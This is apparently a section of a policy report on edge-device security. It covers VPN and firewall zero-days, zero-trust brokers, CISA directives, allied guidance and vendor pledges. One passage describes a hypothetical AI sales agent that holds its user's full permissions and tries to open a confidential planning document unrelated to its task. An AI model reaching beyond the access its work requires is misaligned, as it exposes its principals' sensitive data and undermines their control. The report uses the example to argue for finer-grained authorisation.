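An organisation can get most of these checks without a cloud broker by placing its own proxy in front of its applications, as Google did. But the proxy then has to accept connections from the internet, which makes it an edge device like any other.

Google's Access Proxy exposes more code to strangers so that it can show users a readable refusal page. The proxy could have refused an encrypted connection from any machine without a valid certificate, but users would then have seen an obscure browser error that Google could not reword. Instead, it accepts the connection and returns the refusal page, so strangers can reach the code that handles web requests. Rose and colleagues warn more generally that attackers can discover a web portal of this type, try to get in, or flood it with traffic.

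Google can employ engineers to write, monitor and repair such a proxy. A company that buys one as a feature of its firewall may get another large web application on the same closed appliance, with equally few logs. It would control employees' access better but remain about as exposed to a zero-day. Products of both kinds are sold as zero trust, so buyers need to ask where the component that accepts connections from unauthenticated users runs.

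### Where the exposed code goes

With a cloud broker, the organisation's own boundary exposes very little reachable code. A stranger's packet gets no further than the firewall's packet filter, so exploits like those against GlobalProtect and WatchGuard have no service to reach. This holds only once the old VPN is off, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run old and new systems side by side. For the changeover, CISA advises organisations to keep patching the VPN, give it a dedicated management interface and watch for changes to its configuration.

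Zero-trust access still exposes code to unauthenticated users, but in different places. The broker's web servers, encryption code and program for reading signed login statements are all open to the internet. So is the identity provider's login page. This is often not a new risk, since the VPN relied on that page too, but more now depends on it. In 2023, intruders got into Cloudflare, which itself sells zero-trust access, using credentials stolen in a breach of its identity provider. Every laptop also runs the vendor's client software, which usually has extensive privileges and takes instructions from a remote server. The connector accepts nothing from the internet at large, but it does accept instructions from the broker, so an intruder who controlled the broker could reach the internal network even if the firewall had no open ports.

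Whether the relocated code is safer is therefore an empirical question, and the 2024 guidance does not settle it. CISA counted more than 22 VPN-related flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It gave no matching count for zero-trust products, which fewer organisations had used, and for less time. Some of the guidance's statements about the benefits of cloud access services cite an explanatory page by Palo Alto Networks, which sells them. The guidance also recommends hardware that lets data pass in only one direction for the most consequential systems, and Waterfall Security, which makes such hardware, contributed to the document. None of this makes the advice wrong, but it rests on an engineering argument and a record of VPN failures.

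CISA published guidance in June 2026 to help federal agencies replace their older internet gateways with secure access service edge (SASE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust*. SASE is a bundle of cloud networking and security services that includes zero-trust access.

### What AmberWolf found

David Cash and Richard Warren of the British security firm AmberWolf carried out the best public test of the relocated code. They spent seven months examining products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point, and presented the results at the DEF CON hacking conference on 9 August 2025. The abstract of their talk, *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (2025), says that many leading products inherit weaknesses of older VPNs and add new ones in the cloud.

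Zscaler's flaw, CVE-2025-54982, was in the identity check. Its server did not properly verify the signature on SAML statements, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. A Network World article reposted by CISO2CISO explains that attackers could forge the proof of a login. In the payroll example, an outsider could have written a statement naming the employee and sent it to the broker without contacting the identity provider. A strong password and security key would have made no difference. A customer that also required a certificate from the laptop's security chip might still have been safe, provided the service enforced that check independently. WA SOC's *Zscaler Critical Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government, rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

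Like WatchGuard's flaw, Zscaler's was in code that handles a login before the user is authenticated. However, Zscaler's was a logic error rather than a memory error, and exploits for logic errors tend to work every time.

In Check Point's Harmony SASE, formerly Perimeter 81, the researchers found encryption keys written into the software, which exposed customers' data through diagnostic logs. *Multiple ZTNA Products Authentication Bypass*, a notice from FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the competing vendor Fortinet, apparently describes the same flaw and adds that an attacker could obtain login tokens belonging to several customers. A token proves that a login has already succeeded, so a thief who presents a valid one may not need the password or the second factor.

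In Netskope's older case, the client software enrolled with a fixed key for each organisation. An attacker who obtained the key could enrol their own client and impersonate a user, and customers could not replace or cancel a leaked key. Netskope first published its *Security Advisory ID* (2024) in April 2024, and GCVE (2024) credits the discovery to another researcher, Sander di Wit. AmberWolf drew attention to the flaw again because customers were still vulnerable. NetFoundry's *Lessons from DEF CON 33* says many organisations remained exposed 16 months after disclosure, although NetFoundry sells a rival product and has an interest in saying so.

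FortiGuard Labs knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote its notice, and the Western Australian government had received no reports of any on its networks. That is mildly reassuring, but customers can do little to check this themselves because the evidence of a forged login at the broker would mostly be in the provider's records.

*Is Zero Trust Canceled?*, by the research firm Forrester, accepts that the flaws were significant, mostly as failures of identity and access management, but calls the phrase "total bust" in the talk's title overblown. Forrester is right that a signature-checking error in one product does not refute the principle of checking every request. However, an organisation's safety depends on whether the product it buys carries out that check. Two people found serious faults in three leading products within seven months. A state group with more people and time could presumably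 have found some of them earlier and kept them secret.

### Central patching and a wider view

One good argument for cloud brokers is that the vendor can repair server-side flaws itself. Zscaler applied the server-side fix for its flaw in all its clouds without waiting for thousands of administrators to schedule an upgrade. Administrators can take a long time to patch appliances, and the SonicWall exploit of late 2025 relied partly on flaws that already had patches.

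Central patching mainly shortens the time customers are exposed after a flaw becomes known. Like fast patching of an appliance, it does nothing against a zero-day while only the attackers know of it. Some fixes also require customers to act. Netskope told its customers to review their deployments and switch on the secure enrolment method themselves, which is presumably why so many had not done so. Flaws in client software need an update on each laptop. Even for the Zscaler flaw, FortiGuard Labs advised customers to replace any credentials that might have been exposed.

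A provider can also run endpoint detection on its own servers, keep full logs for as long as it likes, and notice when the same odd request arrives at many customers. The owner of a single appliance can usually do none of this. Google found central logging valuable for reconstructing incidents, according to Cittadini and colleagues. Better detection may be the strongest argument for a well-run broker, since intruders on appliances often stay hidden for months. But it depends on how diligently the provider looks, which a customer cannot readily judge from outside.

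Defenders also point out that a thief with one employee's credentials reaches only that employee's applications. This greatly limits the damage, though Rose and colleagues expect attackers to adapt by targeting accounts with access to what they want. An intruder with a personnel officer's credentials and laptop may still be able to open the employee database.

Google itself now considers granting access by application too coarse. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) calls BeyondCorp "legacy" and proposes authorising each action on each piece of data, partly because AI agents make far more requests than people do and often hold all the permissions of the person they work for. In the paper's example, an AI sales agent that is allowed to read sales reports tries to open a confidential planning document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp lets it through because the user, the agent and the machine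 are all genuine. The new system would also consider that the user handles only financial-services accounts in one region and that the document is unrelated to that work. It could then refuse, or require a manager's approval or a touch of a security key.

The example illustrates the design but does not test it. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, report that early deployments at Google have improved abuse detection, but they give no figures. The design also requires a detailed record of who works on what and which documents are most sensitive. Rose and colleagues had already warned that an intruder could learn from stored access policies which accounts are worth stealing, and an intruder would learn more from this record.

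### One provider, many customers

The most serious objection to cloud brokers is that they concentrate risk. If a provider's identity check fails, it may fail for every customer at once, and an intruder who takes control of the broker could send instructions to every customer's connector. Rose and colleagues note that a compromised policy administrator could grant access that the rules forbid.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 organisations each have a 1% chance per year of a break-in through their remote access. If they run separate appliances and the break-ins are independent, about 50 organisations will be broken into in a typical year. If they all use one broker, which has a 1% chance per year of a complete compromise, then in most years none will be broken into, but about once a century all 5,000 will be. The risk to any single organisation is the same in both cases, but the broker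 is much worse for a government that has to worry about hospitals, ministries and power companies failing together.

Real appliances lie somewhere between these cases. Their failures are also linked, because one exploit works on every copy of a product. But attackers still have to use the exploit on each target separately, and each use risks detection. A flaw like Zscaler's would also have required a forged login for each customer. Attackers avoid most of this work only if they compromise the broker itself or obtain a secret that works across customers, as Check Point's apparently did.

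The 1% would not stay fixed either. A broker with thousands of customers is worth far more effort to a state group than any one company's firewall, but it also has a far larger security team than most of those companies. Nobody has published the figures needed to say which effect is larger. An organisation that a state already wants to break into probably gains if the provider's defences are better than its own. An organisation that would never have attracted a state's attention has less to gain against states, because it now shares a broker with organisations that do attract it.

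Dependence on one provider also means that an error there can stop every employee from working, which Rose and colleagues list among the main threats to such designs. They add that products from different vendors often cannot exchange policies and data, so a customer that loses confidence in its provider after a security failure may face a long and expensive move. Google prepared for failures of its own proxy by keeping local copies of the data the proxy needs and building repair routes that bypass it. A customer of a cloud service needs an equivalent, but keeping the old VPN running for emergencies would leave a gateway exposed to the internet.

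An owner can limit what a compromised broker can do. Google's applications accept the identity information that the Access Proxy attaches to a request, so an intruder in control of the proxy could presumably pose as any employee. For SSH, the protocol that administrators use to run commands on a remote machine, the session has its own encryption inside the proxied connection, and the destination server can check the user's certificate itself. The proxy decides whether the session may start, but controlling the proxy does not give an intruder the user's key. An organisation can protect its most valuable systems in the same way by having each one verify a hardware-held key directly. The broker then cannot inspect that traffic, so the owner loses some monitoring.

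## Government orders and allied guidance

The United States has turned some of these engineering arguments into binding rules for federal civilian agencies. CISA can issue these agencies a binding operational directive (BOD), which sets a standing rule, or an emergency directive (ED), which responds to a particular threat or incident. Allied governments have mostly issued advice instead.

Government orders and guidance are good evidence of what officials concluded, sometimes from intrusions that the public never heard about. They are much weaker evidence that the measures worked, because CISA publishes detailed duties and deadlines but few results. Most of the public record of compliance comes from an outside scan, a heavily redacted military audit and CISA's warnings that agencies had not finished the required work.

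### BOD 23-02: exposed management interfaces

CISA issued BOD 23-02 on 13 June 2023. In its press release, CISA (2023) pointed to recent attack campaigns and the danger of improperly configured devices. Under the directive, an agency that discovers an exposed management interface has 14 days to take it off the internet or put zero-trust access control in front of it.

CISA's implementation guidance, *BOD 23-02*, covers routers, switches, firewalls, VPN gateways, proxies, load balancers and the remote-control ports built into servers. Almost any barrier counts as removing a management interface from the internet, including a separate internal network, an address that the internet cannot reach, or a firewall rule. If an agency chooses zero-trust access instead, the component that enforces it must be separate from the device, because a flaw in the management interface could otherwise let an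 attacker bypass the check. CISA prefers the zero-trust option but concedes that removing the interface may be quicker.

Under the directive, CISA scans federal networks from outside and notifies an agency if it finds an exposed management interface. Agencies do not have to list their management interfaces, but one that cannot meet the 14-day deadline must submit a plan within that time. An outside scan is a sensible test because it can catch mistakes like those of the Palo Alto Networks customers who put the management page back on the internet through their VPN's network interface. But it finds only what the scanner recognises and can connect to at that moment.

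About two weeks after the directive, the scanning company Censys (2023) published a search of more than 50 federal civilian organisations and sub-organisations. Among some 13,000 internet-facing machines, it found nearly 250 web interfaces of network devices, including Cisco, Fortinet and SonicWall products. The 14-day deadline runs from the discovery of each interface, so the findings did not prove that agencies had disobeyed the directive. CISA told The Record, a cyber security news site, that it was helping agencies fix exposed interfaces promptly and using commercial scanning tools to find them. Without a later count by the same method, the Censys figure is only a baseline.

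BOD 23-02 also does not restrict the user gateway. Seven months after CISA issued it, attackers were breaking into VPN products on federal networks by a route the directive did not cover.

### The order to disconnect Ivanti VPNs

On 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two flaws in Connect Secure, its VPN appliance, and Policy Secure, a product that controls which users and devices may join a network. Used together, the flaws let an outsider bypass the login and run commands. Attackers had been using them since December, and Ivanti released its first patches only on 31 January. Until then, owners could apply a temporary configuration change and run a tool that looked for altered files. In its first order, ED 24-01 of 19 January, CISA told civilian agencies to apply such mitigations immediately and report any sign of compromise.

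On 31 January CISA stopped relying on mitigation and, in *Supplemental Direction V1*, ordered agencies to disconnect every Connect Secure and Policy Secure product by 11:59 pm on Friday 2 February. Some attackers had found ways around the mitigations and detection methods, and others had removed enough traces to make the file-checking tool unreliable.

An agency could reconnect a device if it did the following:

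1. It saved the configuration, reset the device to its factory state, and rebuilt it with a supported software version.
2. It loaded the configuration again, then revoked and replaced the certificates, keys and passwords that the device had held or exposed.

CISA also required every agency running the products to assume that intruders had compromised the network accounts associated with them. By 1 March, each agency had to reset those accounts' passwords twice and cancel the tokens that keep users logged in. Removing the appliance alone would have left intruders with working credentials for the systems behind it.

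Nine days later, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* was more pessimistic about the devices but did not tighten the conditions for returning them to service. It told defenders to assume that a sophisticated intruder might have hidden deeply enough to survive a factory reset and then lie dormant, and it described continued use of the products as a significant risk. Agencies could still bring them back after a factory reset, provided that they installed later security updates within 48 hours. CISA did not explain why it still allowed this. Presumably some agencies had no other way to give their staff remote access and would have struggled to give up their VPNs at two days' notice.

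CISA officials said around 15 agencies had been using the products, according to The Record, but would not confirm whether attackers had compromised any of those agencies. CISA itself later turned out to be one of the victims. The order required agencies to report their progress, and CISA to report to senior officials by 1 June 2024, so the government probably has a fuller record of compliance.

### What the Pentagon's auditors found

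CISA's orders do not apply to military systems, so the Pentagon's network command issued its own. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) reports nine orders between 9 January and 26 February 2024. The first came a day before Ivanti's public disclosure, because Ivanti had privately warned the customers most at risk. The auditors examined five of the 45 areas into which the department divides responsibility for its network and concluded that those five had generally complied.

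Officials missed some Ivanti VPNs because their inventory listed the devices under Juniper, an earlier owner of the product line. Before formally passing on the orders, one organisation had also reported that it had no such VPNs. When the VPNs were found, the network command let their owner keep using them until replacements were ready, provided it took certain precautions. The owner did not take all the precautions, and nobody had a process for checking.

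The published audit withholds the names of the organisations and the number of devices, so readers cannot estimate from it how often this happens. The failure happened because a defender searched for the wrong product name. The auditors recommended that future orders list every current, previous and alternative name of a product, and that the department keep its inventories up to date. They also noted that the nine orders had come so quickly that some replaced or cancelled tasks in earlier ones.

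### ED 25-03: Cisco firewalls

CISA's *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025, dealt with Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), a firewall that can also serve as a VPN gateway. An advanced group was exploiting zero-days in it to run code without logging in. The group had also altered the device's read-only memory, which holds the first instructions it runs, so that the group's access survived restarts and software upgrades. CISA did not name a country, but Palo Alto Networks' researchers attributed the activity to a group based in China.

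The agencies had little more than a day, until the end of 26 September, to send CISA a core dump (a copy of the device's working memory) from every public-facing ASA hardware appliance. If CISA found a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device at once but leave it switched on. Agencies had to disconnect apparently clean appliances permanently by 30 September if Cisco's support for the model ended by that date, unless they could show a critical need. If support ran until August 2026, they had to patch the appliances by 26 September and install every later update within 48 hours. The same patching rule applied to virtual ASA firewalls and to Cisco's Firepower Threat Defense products. A complete inventory was due on 2 October.

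An emergency order, like a patch, can come only after someone has discovered the attack. Few governments could have acted much faster once the directive was out, but the intruders had started long before. Cisco had been investigating the attacks with government agencies since May, and it assessed that the group had been able to alter the read-only memory since at least 2024.

Compliance turned out to be worse than agencies had reported. The Record's *Federal agencies not fully patching vulnerable Cisco devices* describes CISA's November 2025 review of their reports, which found that agencies had marked devices as patched after installing a version that was still vulnerable. CISA was tracking active exploitation of such versions within civilian agencies. CISA's accompanying notice, *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities*, adds that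 multiple organisations had believed they were up to date, which suggests confusion over version numbers more than neglect.

A correct patch was not always enough either. In April 2026 CISA (2026) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of FIRESTARTER, a backdoor for Cisco firewalls that survives both patching and an ordinary restart. CISA had noticed suspicious connections from a Firepower device at one civilian agency and found the malware on it. According to The Record's report *CISA*, the intruders had installed FIRESTARTER before the directive of 25 September and used it to return in March 2026 without needing the original flaws again. A second piece of malware let them bypass the login checks to open VPN sessions, and gave them the device's administrator passwords, certificates and private keys.

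The September directive had said that Firepower's start-up checks would detect the known tampering with read-only memory. FIRESTARTER apparently persists in some other way, because cutting the power removes it but would not undo changes to read-only memory. CISA now ordered agencies to check for the malware and install updates by 24 April. SecurityWeek gives 30 April as the deadline for a hard reset. Owners had to wait for CISA's instruction before disconnecting the power, presumably so that investigators would not lose the contents of the device's memory.

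This infected firewall shows that an agency's report of a completed patch, even if accurate, is not evidence that the device is clean. One case cannot establish how many other firewalls were infected. CISA discovered the problem through its own monitoring of agency connections, roughly six months after the agencies' first deadlines. A private company would not ordinarily have that monitoring.

### BOD 26-02: devices without support

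In February 2026 CISA turned from single products to a whole class of equipment. BOD 26-02 concerns end-of-support devices, whose makers no longer issue security fixes. CISA justified it by widespread campaigns in which advanced attackers exploited such devices at the edge of networks. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the timetable, which runs from the date of the directive:

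| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update edge devices that can take an update without disrupting critical functions |
| 3 months | Make an inventory of devices on CISA's end-of-support list |
| 12 months | Remove devices that were already out of support, and replace them with supported ones |
| 18 months | Remove all other end-of-support edge devices identified |
| 24 months | Have a continuous process for finding devices that are near or past the end of support |

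By December 2026, only the directive's inventory deadline had passed. The first compulsory removals are due in February 2027, so it is too early to judge the directive by its results. CISA cannot fine an agency that misses a deadline, but it tracks agencies' progress with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House body that oversees their spending.

The order of the steps makes sense given the Pentagon's experience, since an agency cannot remove a firewall it does not know it has. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*, the directive also covers some equipment that agencies do not run themselves, including contracts for managed network hardware and for services hosted on an agency's behalf.

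Removing unsupported devices protects against flaws that may never be patched. A flaw in a supported firewall leaves its owner vulnerable until the maker releases a patch and the owner installs it, but any group that learns of a flaw in an unsupported firewall may be able to exploit it indefinitely. However, a supported device can have a zero-day just as easily. Ivanti was supporting the VPNs that agencies had to disconnect in 2024, and Cisco was still issuing updates for the Firepower device that carried FIRESTARTER. An agency could meet every deadline in BOD 26-02 and remain vulnerable to a similar attack.

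New equipment might contain more unknown flaws than old equipment, because it has more features and researchers have had less time to examine it. This risk makes it worth checking what code a replacement exposes, but it hardly justifies keeping the old device, whose known flaws nobody will fix.

### The allied guide of February 2025

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. In February 2025 their cyber security agencies published a package on edge devices. It contained a short guide for executives, a longer one for technical staff, and, for manufacturers, a specification of the logs and forensic features that their products should have. The technical guide, *Mitigation strategies for edge devices*, came from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and also draws on US, Canadian, New Zealand, British and Japanese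 standards. It gives seven strategies:

1. Know the edge. Organisations should find every device on their boundary and replace those that are out of support. ASD often finds devices missing from owners' records, or firewalls offering a VPN login that nobody uses.
2. Buy devices that are secure by design. Buyers should examine how quickly and openly a vendor has dealt with past flaws, check deliveries for tampering, and install trusted software before first use.
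3. Harden and update. Owners should follow the vendor's security settings, scan for missing patches at least daily, and consider automatic updates. They should look for signs of compromise before they patch.
4. Use strong authentication. Staff should log in with a method that resists phishing, and the accounts on edge devices should be separate from the main corporate directory.
5. Switch off unneeded features and ports, including unused VPN services and programming interfaces.
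6. Secure management interfaces. They should be on a dedicated network, with a list of permitted addresses, and never directly on the internet.
7. Send logs to a central system, where an intruder on the device will find it harder to delete them.

Over two months, ASD saw 17.9 million internet-visible devices in Australia and identified 212,000 of them, just over 1%, as edge devices. That small share makes a national inventory look feasible, though ASD could count only the devices it recognised.

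The agencies did not rank the seven strategies, which differ a good deal in how well they protect against a zero-day. The guide's own case study, the Ivanti attacks of 2023 and 2024, illustrates this. Fast patching would not have stopped the first intrusions, because no patch existed. Strong authentication would not have stopped them either, because the attackers bypassed the login, but it would have made the passwords they captured from the altered login page less useful. Taking the management interface off the internet would have left the VPN service reachable. Switching off an unused Ivanti VPN would have protected its owner from outside attack, but most owners were presumably using theirs.

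Separating the device's accounts from the corporate directory limits what an attacker can do after compromising the device. A firewall often holds an account for looking up employees in the directory, and ASD had seen the Chinese groups APT40 and Volt Typhoon exploit such links to move deeper into networks. The guide also recommends segmentation, which divides a network into parts and filters the traffic between them. These measures work even while a flaw is unknown, as long as the device has no other route to valuable systems.

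Central logging is less certain to help, because the attackers in the Ivanti campaign disabled logging on the appliance. A central copy would preserve the records sent before that point, and the sudden stop in logs might alert someone, but the appliance would not record what the attackers did afterwards.

In the guide, the agencies assume that organisations will keep their edge devices. For a VPN whose login page must be reachable from the internet, they recommend stronger login methods instead of a design that hides the page. They accept that zero-trust access reduces dependence on the network boundary, but maintain that it will never remove the need for a secure edge. This is true in the narrow sense that any connected organisation still needs a router or firewall, but that device does not need to accept incoming connections.

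### Britain's presumption and the Dutch forecast

In 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that organisations should consider products on their perimeter harmful until proven otherwise, because most were not designed to be secure and attackers had realised this. It advised owners to ask the vendor for evidence that a product was designed to be secure and, if there is none, to prefer a version hosted in the vendor's cloud.

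The US orders let a supported device stay until somebody finds attackers exploiting it, whereas the British presumption puts the burden of proof on the maker, so the device should go unless the maker can justify it. Of these positions, only the British one addresses flaws nobody has found yet. It is hard to decide what would count as proof, because a clean record may mean only that no one has looked, and customers usually cannot inspect an appliance's software. The same doubt applies to the cloud services that would replace the appliance. AmberWolf's findings suggest that there is no more reason to presume an access broker safe, although breaking into the vendor does not immediately give an attacker a device inside the customer's network.

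In June 2024 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for vigilance in *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices*, after military intelligence found that a Chinese campaign against Fortinet firewalls was far larger than first thought. Security Boulevard's *Dutch Intelligence Warns China's Cyber Capabilities Now Equal to the US* (2026) reports that by April 2026 military intelligence expected a further increase in campaigns against routers, firewalls and VPNs that year. Military intelligence also reported that Chinese espionage campaigns had gained access to routers at smaller Dutch hosting and internet providers in 2025.

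On 7 October 2026 the Dutch military and general intelligence services issued a joint warning, *Cyber Advisory Edge devices systematically targeted by Chinese cyber threat actors* (AIVD, 2026). They expect the number of Chinese attacks through vulnerable edge devices to grow strongly in the coming years. The services worked closely with the national cyber security centre on the advisory's recommendations for organisations.

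The services have intelligence that security companies lack and have followed these campaigns for several years, so their forecast deserves weight. But it gives only a direction, with no figure that anyone could later check. Attacks could increase without more of them succeeding if organisations also reduced their exposure. The forecast alone is also not enough for an owner to decide whether to patch a firewall faster or stop offering a VPN login on it.

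### Remove, restrict or patch

The American orders and the allied advice on taking a device off the internet vary, largely depending on whether the device is unsupported, under attack, or apparently healthy.

| Document | What should happen to the device | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 23-02 (2023) | Restrict: the device stays, but its management interface leaves the internet or gets separate access control | US federal civilian agencies |
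| Ivanti disconnection order (2024) | Remove, with return allowed after a reset, an update and new credentials | US federal civilian agencies that used the products |
| UK perimeter argument (2024) | Remove, unless the maker can show that the product is secure | Nobody |
| Five Eyes technical guide (2025) | Remove if unsupported; otherwise restrict, patch and monitor | Nobody |
| ED 25-03 (2025, updated 2026) | Remove if compromised or unsupported; otherwise patch and inspect | US federal civilian agencies |
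| BOD 26-02 (2026) | Remove if unsupported; otherwise patch | US federal civilian agencies |

None of the four American orders requires an agency to permanently give up a supported VPN gateway that shows no sign of compromise. CISA has recommended zero-trust access as a replacement but has not required it for user gateways. Norway came closer by advising that SSL VPNs be replaced by set dates, but the usual replacement was another VPN.

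The Ivanti orders suggest that officials can think removal worthwhile and still not require it. CISA warned that the products were a significant risk even after a reset, but let agencies turn them back on. Officials have to weigh the chance of an intrusion against the certainty that staff will lose access to their systems. Agencies also differ in how soon they could move to something else, so an order that applies to all of them will tend to require only what the slowest can manage.

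Restricting management interfaces is easy enough that BOD 23-02 could impose a general rule with a 14-day deadline, and the firmest advice in the Five Eyes guide is on the same point. Within its narrow scope, BOD 23-02 is also the only one of the four orders that protects supported devices before anyone knows of a flaw. The others respond to a known attack or a published end-of-support date.

### Who has to comply

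CISA's directives bind federal civilian agencies. They do not cover military or intelligence systems, or others that the law classes as national security systems. State governments and private companies do not have to follow them, but CISA encourages everyone to follow the same advice. Its alert on management interfaces (CISA, 2023) recommends it to all organisations, and CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet with the FBI and the UK centre, does the same for BOD 26-02. The Five Eyes guide and the Dutch advisory are also voluntary.

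The American orders therefore generally do not apply to private AI developers, even those that run the same Cisco or Ivanti products as a government department. The main exception is a company that operates a system on behalf of an agency or sells it a cloud service. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, passes CISA's directives on to their providers, as FedRAMP (2023) did with BOD 23-02.

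In response to the update to ED 25-03, FedRAMP (2026) told every authorised provider on 23 April to look for the listed Cisco devices and to report by 29 April, even if it had none. Providers with such devices had to check them for signs of compromise. If they found none, they had to install the updates by the end of 24 April and then unplug the devices from power by 29 April, because an ordinary restart would not remove the malware. Any provider that ignored the notice would be publicly identified as not following the programme's rules.

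These duties apply within the FedRAMP boundary, the set of systems that make up the authorised service. An AI developer that sells a chatbot to federal agencies might have to inspect the firewalls in front of that service but not the office VPN its researchers use to reach their training systems. BOD 23-02 is narrower still because it covers the devices in an agency's own inventory, which can include rented computing infrastructure but will rarely include anything behind a finished application that the agency uses over the internet.

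## Vendor pledges and vendors' own reports

CISA's directives and the allied guides are mostly for device owners, who can restrict or unplug a firewall but depend on its maker to rewrite the software. In May 2024 CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge for makers, a set of voluntary promises that 68 software companies had signed by its launch.

The companies' own accounts of what they have done since are weak evidence that their products became safer, because each company chooses what to report and nobody audits the reports. The accounts are more useful as lists of technical changes, which outsiders can compare with later attacks.

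### The pledge and its signers

Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a maker promises a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals. The goals differ in how much they could do against a zero-day that works before login:

| Goal | Example of progress | Likely effect on such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| More multi-factor authentication | Switch it on by default | Does not stop the break-in, but makes captured passwords less useful |
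| Fewer default passwords | Give each device a random first password | None |
| Fewer flaws of a whole class | Write new products in memory-safe languages | May prevent the flaw |
| Wider installation of patches | Install updates automatically | Protects owners only once a patch exists |
| A disclosure policy | Allow good-faith testing and promise not to sue | A researcher may find the flaw first |
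| Better vulnerability records | Publish identifiers for serious flaws promptly | Tells owners which patches are urgent |
| Evidence of intrusions | Include logs in the basic product | Helps owners find the intruder |

Vendors that sign the pledge decide how to show progress. They may start with a few products and choose a single class of flaw to reduce. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor checks whether vendors keep it. None of the seven goals requires a vendor to reduce the code that a device exposes to strangers, so a vendor could meet them all and still sell a VPN with a large web application facing the internet. The pledge covers enterprise software and excludes physical products such as internet-connected gadgets, so it is unclear how far it applies to appliances.

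CISA had wanted firmer commitments. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives pushed back on the original version because they feared CISA was trying to regulate software by other means. The softer text probably helped attract signers. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, an undated list of 267 companies, includes Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and also Zscaler and Netskope, whose zero-trust products AmberWolf tested. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), an article by the security company Bright Defense, puts the number of signers at 367 in July 2026.

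The three senior advisers who ran the programme have all left. One of them, Jack Cable, said after six months that the programme had exceeded expectations, in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. He left at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025. The pledge was still open to new signers in mid-2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lord and Zabierek started a non-profit, the Software Safety Institute, in November 2026 to continue the work outside government.

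### Ivanti's rebuilt VPN

Ivanti has described its changes in more detail than most makers of edge devices. Its chief executive promised an overhaul in April 2024, after attacks led CISA to order agencies to disconnect Ivanti's VPNs. Ivanti says it was the first company to sign the pledge and that its security team has grown more than eightfold over a few years.

The main result is version 25.X of Connect Secure, released in 2025. Ivanti replaced the web server, moved the product to a current operating system and encrypted the disk. It also switched on SELinux, which restricts what each program may do even if an attacker controls it. These changes go well beyond what the pledge requires.

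In October 2026 attackers broke into Connect Secure again. Adair (2026), in *A Series of Unauthenticated Events*, describes how Volexity traced suspicious activity at a customer to a fully patched appliance. Since 3 October, an unidentified group had been using a chain of unknown flaws to bypass the appliance's login, run commands and take full control of it. The group then extracted the credentials that the appliance used to look up employees, and searched the company's directory for administrator passwords and recovery keys for encrypted disks. Volexity thought, with low confidence, that the group was criminal.

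Ivanti released a patch on 13 October for two of the three flaws Volexity had found. *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by 2 November Ivanti had fixed two more flaws from the same attacks. According to a security vendor's notice, *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2026-111357* (Alum, 2026), an owner who had installed the October patch at once was still vulnerable to those two flaws.

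The appliance Volexity examined ran version 22.8, the older line, so the break-in did not test the full rebuild. But Alum lists November fixes for both 22.8 and 25.1, which suggests that some of the flawed code remained in the new version. It is not known whether the same chain would have given attackers full control of 25.1 despite its SELinux protections.

### Why the count proves little

*CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited* (Greig, 2026) reports that the October flaw was the sixth in Ivanti's products that CISA had added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026. The two fixed by November bring the total to at least eight. A count like this cannot show that the pledge failed.

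Ivanti argues that disclosing more flaws is a sign that it is searching harder. *Delivering on Our Commitment to Empower Customers with Future-Proof Solutions*, a letter from its chief executive, calls disclosure evidence of "rigorous scrutiny". CISA likewise warns that a vendor's count of published flaws may rise for a while as the vendor improves. The argument is fair for counts of all published flaws, but much weaker for zero-days, which attackers found before the company did.

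The count of exploited flaws has other problems. It includes all of Ivanti's products, not only the VPN, and CISA lists each flaw separately, so the October attacks alone produced three entries. Attackers choose products partly by who uses them, and investigators find more zero-days in the products they examine most. Much of the vulnerable code is probably older than the pledge.

Even a real improvement would be hard to see in such small numbers. Suppose attackers exploit an average of four flaws a year in a vendor's products, independently of each other. About one year in five will have six or more by chance. If the vendor then halves the average to two, about one year in seven will still have four or more. In practice flaws come in clusters, so the real variation is larger. Nobody knows how many flaws attackers would have exploited if the vendor had never signed the pledge.

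Comparing vendors is difficult for the same reasons. Palo Alto Networks disclosed CVE-2024-0012, which let attackers gain administrator access without logging in, six months after the pledge's launch. Cisco has since had the zero-days in its ASA firewalls and in Catalyst SD-WAN Manager. Neither company is among the ten listed in CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, while Fortinet is listed with two reports. Ivanti is also missing, although it has published several accounts of its work, so a company's absence from that page does not mean it has nothing to report.

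Fortinet made one of the larger design changes by any signer when it removed SSL VPN tunnel mode from its firewalls. Its record on prompt disclosure is weaker. In November 2025 it published CVE-2025-64446, a flaw in its FortiWeb firewall for websites that attackers were already using, more than two weeks after releasing a version that fixed the flaw without mentioning it. A single case is stronger evidence for this goal than for the others, because the vendor controls when it publishes an identifier. Owners had no particular reason to hurry to install the new version, and some attackers already knew of the flaw, which weakens the argument that silence gives owners time to patch before attackers find out.

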